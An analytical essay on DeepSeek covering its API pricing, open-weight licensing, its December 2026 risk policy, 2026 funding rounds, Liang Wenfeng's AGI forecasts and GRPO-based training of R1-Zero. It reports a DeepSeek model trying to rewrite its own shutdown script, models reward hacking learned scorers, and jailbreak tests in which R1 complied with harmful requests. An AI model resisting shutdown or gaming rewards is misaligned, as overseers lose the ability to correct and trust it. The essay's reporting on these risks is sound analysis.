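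DeepSeek sets its API prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. The speaker says Nvidia's cards last five years, which is six times as long, so equipment used for that whole period brings in six times what it cost. He calls this a sixfold profit, but it is income, and DeepSeek still has to subtract the cost of hardware, electricity and staff.

Anyone may download the model and sell access to it, but running it cheaply takes a lot of engineering. The speaker supposes that an outsider's costs might be 20 times DeepSeek's. At DeepSeek's price, the outsider would need 200 months to recover the cost of its equipment, which would wear out long before then. If DeepSeek charged a hundred times its own cost, the outsider could recover its money in a year and could charge much less than DeepSeek.

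| Outsider's cost compared with DeepSeek's | Payback if DeepSeek charges 6 times its cost | Payback if DeepSeek charges 100 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 40 months | 2.4 months |
| 6 times | 60 months | 3.6 months |
| 20 times | 200 months | 12 months |

An outsider breaks even when its cost disadvantage equals DeepSeek's markup, so the result depends mainly on the factor of 20. The speaker gives no evidence for that figure, and earlier in the meeting he puts Alibaba's and Tencent's costs at only "several times" DeepSeek's. If that means four times, an outsider could already make money at the sixfold price. DeepSeek is also helping to shrink its advantage. The speaker wants outsiders to run the models well, and the download page for V4.1-Flash has instructions for vLLM and SGLang, two free programs that run models efficiently.

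The sixfold figure is also fragile because it assumes that the chips stay busy and prices stay constant for five years. If the price of the same work halved every year, the equipment would bring in only 2.3 times its cost. The speaker expects Huawei's chips to last three years at most, which would reduce the multiple to 3.6 even at constant prices. A large competitor might also accept losses, as Liang said several did in the price war of 2024.

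If the factor is 20, DeepSeek could triple its price before outsiders could compete. Liang says demand would hardly fall if the price doubled. He keeps it lower because he and his staff want everyone to be able to afford the models, and he recalls employees cheering when he cut one model's price by three quarters. On this account, open weights limit how much DeepSeek can charge, and that limit depends on how much better its engineers are than everyone else's.

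### Weights cannot be recalled

Misuse did not come up in the 2024 interview. A company that runs a closed model can filter requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy and run it without the filters. The restrictions in DeepSeek's older licence gave the company at least a legal claim against some abusers, but it gave up that claim when it moved to the MIT licence.

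DeepSeek addressed the problem in its policy of 3 December 2026. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek issues AI risk policy, with stricter review for opening its strongest models") that the company acknowledges it has less control over a model after releasing the weights. It will therefore approve online services and downloads separately and, before opening a model, test it without the filters. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without filters and 12% with them.

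DeepSeek will compare each new model with existing ones on the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

- **L1:** The model is weaker in that area than the strongest open model. DeepSeek may release the weights after its standard checks.
- **L2:** It matches or beats the strongest open model but not the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, reduce the risks and get approval from an internal ethics committee.
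- **L3:** It matches or beats the leading closed models. DeepSeek may release the weights only if it has documented a sufficient margin of safety below those red lines, and the committee must again approve.

Comparing models in this way has some logic, because releasing a model adds little danger if people can already download a more dangerous one. But both standards rise over time. As long as the leading closed models stay ahead, a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could make very capable models available without any of them counting as L3. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek has not committed to publishing its full safety analysis for L3 models. The committee has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and teams, although it can invite outside experts.

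*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* ("DeepSeek has just rewritten the rules! Not every model can be open source") (Cheng Qian 程茜, 2026) stresses the change in DeepSeek's policy, while ChinaTechNews stresses that the company reaffirmed its commitment to open weights. Both are right, because DeepSeek still intends to publish its weights but has set out grounds for withholding some, which Liang did not do in 2024. The conditions become strictest if DeepSeek catches up with the leading American labs, as Liang wants it to. There is a good case for withholding a model that would help people make biological weapons, but outsiders will find it hard to tell such a decision from a commercial one if they cannot see the analysis behind it.

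DeepSeek cannot recall its released weights, so part of Liang's promise will also last. If the company closed its future models, people could still use and modify V4.1-Flash.

### The funding rounds of 2026

In July 2024 Liang said he had "no financing plans in the short term", and DeepSeek did not take outside money until almost two years later. He had no outside shareholders to satisfy when he made his open-source promise.

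The first round, in June 2026, raised over 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself. Some English reports are wrong by a factor of ten, probably because 50 billion in Chinese is written as 500亿 (500 units of 100 million). The second round, in October, raised about 100 billion yuan, though DeepSeek has not announced the amount. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), citing earlier reports, gives the final amount as about 105.5 billion yuan and values the company at 615.5 billion after the round. Company records show that the new investors hold 17.3%, which fits those figures. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* give similar totals in dollars.

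Shareholders do not seem able to force Liang to close the models. Yicai reported in November that he still controlled the company. The largest investors in the second round, Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL, each provided about 9.6% of the money, which corresponds to less than 2% of DeepSeek. If the first round went ahead at the $45 billion valuation TMTPOST reported in May, outsiders own roughly a quarter of the company after both rounds. The first investors also knew that Liang put AGI research before profit. Several shareholders have their own reasons to like open models. Tencent, for instance, has run DeepSeek's models in its own products.

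Pressure is more likely to come from the valuation. The speaker in the transcript expected DeepSeek to cover all its costs once it earned about $1 billion a year from its API, and investors have since valued it at about 90 times that. He told them that selling API access could support a listed company even if technical progress stopped, and that he thought he could satisfy public shareholders while pursuing AGI. If income grows because people use the models more, open weights need not limit that growth. If investors want much higher prices, his example shows why they would also want the weights closed. Gonzalez reports that analysts expect DeepSeek to go public soon, which would bring in shareholders Liang did not choose.

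The Chinese government could also restrict releases, whatever Liang and his investors want. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed requiring companies to get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad. Brand and Lambert think people overreacted, because open-source technologies would receive approval automatically, but the same system could later support tighter control.

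## AGI in two, five or ten years

Late in the July 2024 interview, Waves asked Liang how long AGI would take and what the landmarks on DeepSeek's roadmap were. "It could be two, five, or ten years," he replied in ChinaTalk's translation, but "it will happen in our lifetimes". He added that people inside DeepSeek did not agree on a roadmap, but the company had bet on three directions: mathematics and code, multimodality (handling images and sound as well as text), and natural language.

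### Scoring the forecasts

Nobody can score Liang's AGI forecast, because he didn't define AGI or assign probabilities to the dates. The second half of his answer allows several more decades, so he could still be right if AGI takes more than ten years.

If Liang had thought the three dates equally likely, the chance of each remaining date would have risen from one-third to one-half when July 2026 passed without any system that researchers agreed to call AGI. The average date would have moved from March 2030 to January 2032. After two years, the expected wait would have fallen only from five years and eight months to five and a half years. If he had given the first date a one-in-ten chance, its passing without AGI would hardly have changed his view.

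The unconfirmed transcript of May 2026 comes closer to defining AGI. In the version on Gelonghui, the speaker says people define AGI differently, but that this does not stop DeepSeek from aiming for it. He compares AI to a new employee, who can do the job after two months of getting to know the company. If you tell that employee to fetch Xiao Wang, they know who that is, but you would have to tell an AI system who Wang is, where to find him and what to watch out for. He says an AI that could learn as the employee does could replace people, but none yet can, so by that standard the two-year estimate was already too early.

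Liang also made a forecast that is easier to check when Waves asked about the six other Chinese start-ups building large models. He said two or three might survive. He thought those with a clear position and careful operations had better odds, and that others might transform themselves completely.

Waves did not list the six, but Chinese commentators usually meant Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiles the founders of Z.ai and Moonshot alongside Liang as leaders of China's top AI companies. StepFun was still releasing its own models in early 2026. 01.AI gave up training the largest models in early 2025, and Baichuan turned to medicine. Four of the six were still building general models in 2026, one more than Liang's upper figure. However, he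 set no deadline, and Baichuan and 01.AI fit his remark about transformation.

In the transcript of the question session translated by The Low Down, the speaker still expects most Chinese companies building foundation models to disappear. He says China has far too many, compared with perhaps three in the United States, and will end up with three or four in real competition. This forecast is harsher than the one from 2024 because it covers the whole industry. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba could fill three of those places.

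### Learning from checkable answers

Liang compared mathematics and code to the board game Go because they are closed systems in which a computer can check the result. He thought an AI might reach a high level of intelligence in such systems by teaching itself. The Chinese text from 暗涌 (Waves) includes the qualifier 有可能 ("it is possible"), which ChinaTalk's translation leaves out.

A model can practise Go, mathematics and coding without a person judging every attempt. In Go, the rules decide who has won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, software can compare the model's answer with it. For code, software can run the model's program and check whether it passes a set of tests.

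DeepSeek was already working on this when Liang spoke. Five months earlier, it had published a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It used GRPO again to train R1-Zero, an experimental model released with R1 in January 2025 and described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The training repeats four steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same question. R1-Zero wrote 16.
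2. A program scores each answer by a fixed rule, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. R1-Zero could also earn a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the right places.
3. Software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

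Suppose the question is to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and the model writes four answers, one of them correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 190 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 200 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 231 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The training reinforces everything the model wrote to reach 210, including any useless or wrong reasoning. With three correct answers and one mistake, the advantage would be +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the mistake, so the mistake would have the largest effect. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

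The model therefore needs questions that it sometimes gets right, and sampling many answers helps. If it solves a question 15.6% of the time, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 49% with four attempts and 93% with 16.

An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model to predict how well an answer will score, then compares the actual score with the prediction. The second model is usually about as large as the first and uses a lot of memory and compute. GRPO compares the score with the group average instead, so it doesn't need the second model. This suited DeepSeek, which was short of chips.

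The first results, in *DeepSeekMath*, were modest. After a small model practised on about 144,000 questions, producing 64 answers to each, its score on a set of competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. Another trained model scored those practice answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek switched to fixed rules because it had found that a model in long training learns to exploit flaws in a scoring model, which is known as reward hacking.

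R1-Zero improved much more. Its training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, and it produced about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers to each question. Nobody had shown it how to reason during this training, yet its answers grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

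These gains support Liang's bet, but R1-Zero started from V3's base model, whose training text contained many worked examples of reasoning, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Without that base model, reinforcement learning would have had few correct answers to reward.

DeepSeek later extended the approach to proofs, where a correct final answer is not enough. For DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, the company trained one model to grade proofs and another to write them. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult American university competition. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each earned 35 of 42 points at the same Olympiad, equivalent to five full solutions. By July 2026, a model from the Chinese social media platform RedNote had become the first AI to get full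 marks at an Olympiad, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

### Work without an answer key

Most human work has no answer key, so a program cannot check whether an essay is good or a business plan is wise. By the time anyone knows whether the plan worked, many other things have affected the outcome. An AI could therefore become superhuman at mathematics and still be mediocre at much of what people do for a living.

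The R1 experiments show this problem. R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed Chinese and English, and did poorly at writing. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more examples of good answers, and a second round of practice in which trained models scored its answers for helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
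| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| Following precise instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The additional training barely helped with the AIME and lowered the olympiad score, but it greatly improved answers to ordinary requests. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more steps risked reward hacking. Guo and colleagues call scaling up this kind of training an open problem for tasks without a reliable check.

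Graders such as the one in DeepSeekMath-V2 may extend the method to some of these tasks, but a proof is still either valid or not. DeepSeek still needs people for less clear-cut work, so it is a long way from an AI that teaches itself. The speaker in the transcript tells investors that solving AI currently "comes down to labelling data".

### The roadmap of May 2026

In 2024 Liang had three bets on how to reach AGI but no agreed roadmap. In the transcript, the speaker calls the route fairly clear, though he grants that other companies see it differently. He describes it as a staircase, with language models at the base and each step depending on the ones before.

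1. **Reasoning:** In 2025, models learned to think through a problem before answering.
2. **Agents:** In 2026, they use that reasoning to carry out longer tasks. The speaker expects agents to reach their limit without being able to replace an employee.
3. **Continual learning:** A model goes on learning from experience after its training, as the new employee does.
4. **AI that develops its successor:** A model that can learn continually can do everything people can, including research, and can build the next version of itself. The speaker expects this to happen gradually.
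5. **Robots:** AI moves into the physical world, where it could do housework and care for the elderly.

The speaker puts robots last because AI could by then do most of their development. He says the reverse order would be exhausting, and that his order lets DeepSeek's staff avoid overtime.

The speaker says reasoning models have surpassed the best humans at olympiad problems and programming, but that the technology stopped there without reaching AGI. On this account, mathematics and code, the first bet, were only a first step, whereas in 2024 Liang thought self-learning in closed systems might be enough for a very high level of intelligence.

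The second bet has lost more of its importance. In 2024 Liang thought multimodality and learning in the real human world might be necessary for AGI. The speaker calls multimodality a component, like web search. He says a model cannot do some tasks without it, but that this does not affect the main research problem. He leaves out video generation, although he considers it a good business. DeepSeek has continued to work on images, and its release list includes an experimental vision model from August (DeepSeek, 2026). The idea of learning in the real world remains in the third and fifth steps.

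The speaker's roadmap now depends on continual learning, and he says nobody in the world has found a method that really works. He compares the research, which needs ideas more than chips, to a lucky dip that anyone at DeepSeek may try. When two investors asked when a breakthrough would come, he gave no date, and his roadmap has no date for AGI either. This is more cautious than "two, five, or ten years", because one step requires a discovery that nobody knows how to schedule.

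The steps toward AGI can overlap. DeepSeek's models already help its researchers, and Liang wants each new model to speed up work on the next, so the fourth step has begun before anyone has completed the third. He expects this to make progress non-linear. But an AI doing research would still need chips to test its ideas, and he considers chips DeepSeek's main shortage.

In late 2026, other forecasters were more willing to give dates. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested training one only on what people knew in 1911 to see whether it could derive general relativity. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. Legg uses that term for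 a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person typically can. Ege Erdil, a researcher who debated the question on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast the same month, gave 2040 as the median date for full automation. He also saw about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert.

Liang's remaining dates are July 2029 and July 2034. The first falls within Hassabis's range, while Legg's deadline is earlier than both and Erdil's median is later than both. Hassabis, Legg and Erdil are forecasting different things, so they disagree less than it appears from their dates. A system could meet Legg's standard in 2027 while people still do a great deal of work until 2040.

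### What the interview left out

Neither Waves nor Liang raised the question of how to keep AGI safe. ChinaTalk noticed a similar gap in DeepSeek's mission statement, which mentions curiosity about the mystery of AGI but not safety or the stakes for humanity. Liang thought AGI could be two years away, which makes the omission harder to justify, even for a small lab with a cheap chatbot.

DeepSeek made its first broad safety promises in December 2024, when it and 16 other Chinese companies signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. The companies promised to test their models for serious risks and to be open about the models' abilities and limits.

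For R1, DeepSeek trained a safety scorer on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Guo and colleagues rate the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of GPT-4o from May 2024, and say an additional risk-control system improves it. They also warn that users can trick R1 into giving dangerous instructions, such as how to make explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes those instructions more practical.

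Outside tests in 2025 were less reassuring. In January, researchers at Cisco tried 50 harmful requests with automated jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), and R1 blocked none of them. GPT-4o failed on 86%, so DeepSeek's comparison was roughly fair but set a low standard. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. That difference is too large to dismiss because the centre belongs to a government competing with China.

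These tests mainly cover misuse. DeepSeek has given less attention to loss of control, the danger most relevant to an AI that develops its successor. When presenting the roadmap, the speaker does not discuss how people would check such a system's work or stop it. Concordia AI found in 2026 that a DeepSeek model sometimes tried to rewrite its own shutdown script, which suggests that he should have discussed this.

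DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes loss of human control among the risks it will assess. But its main conditions concern online services and downloads, and the speaker told investors that DeepSeek builds its models first to be useful to itself. DeepSeek could be using a model to help design its successor well before deciding whether to release that model.
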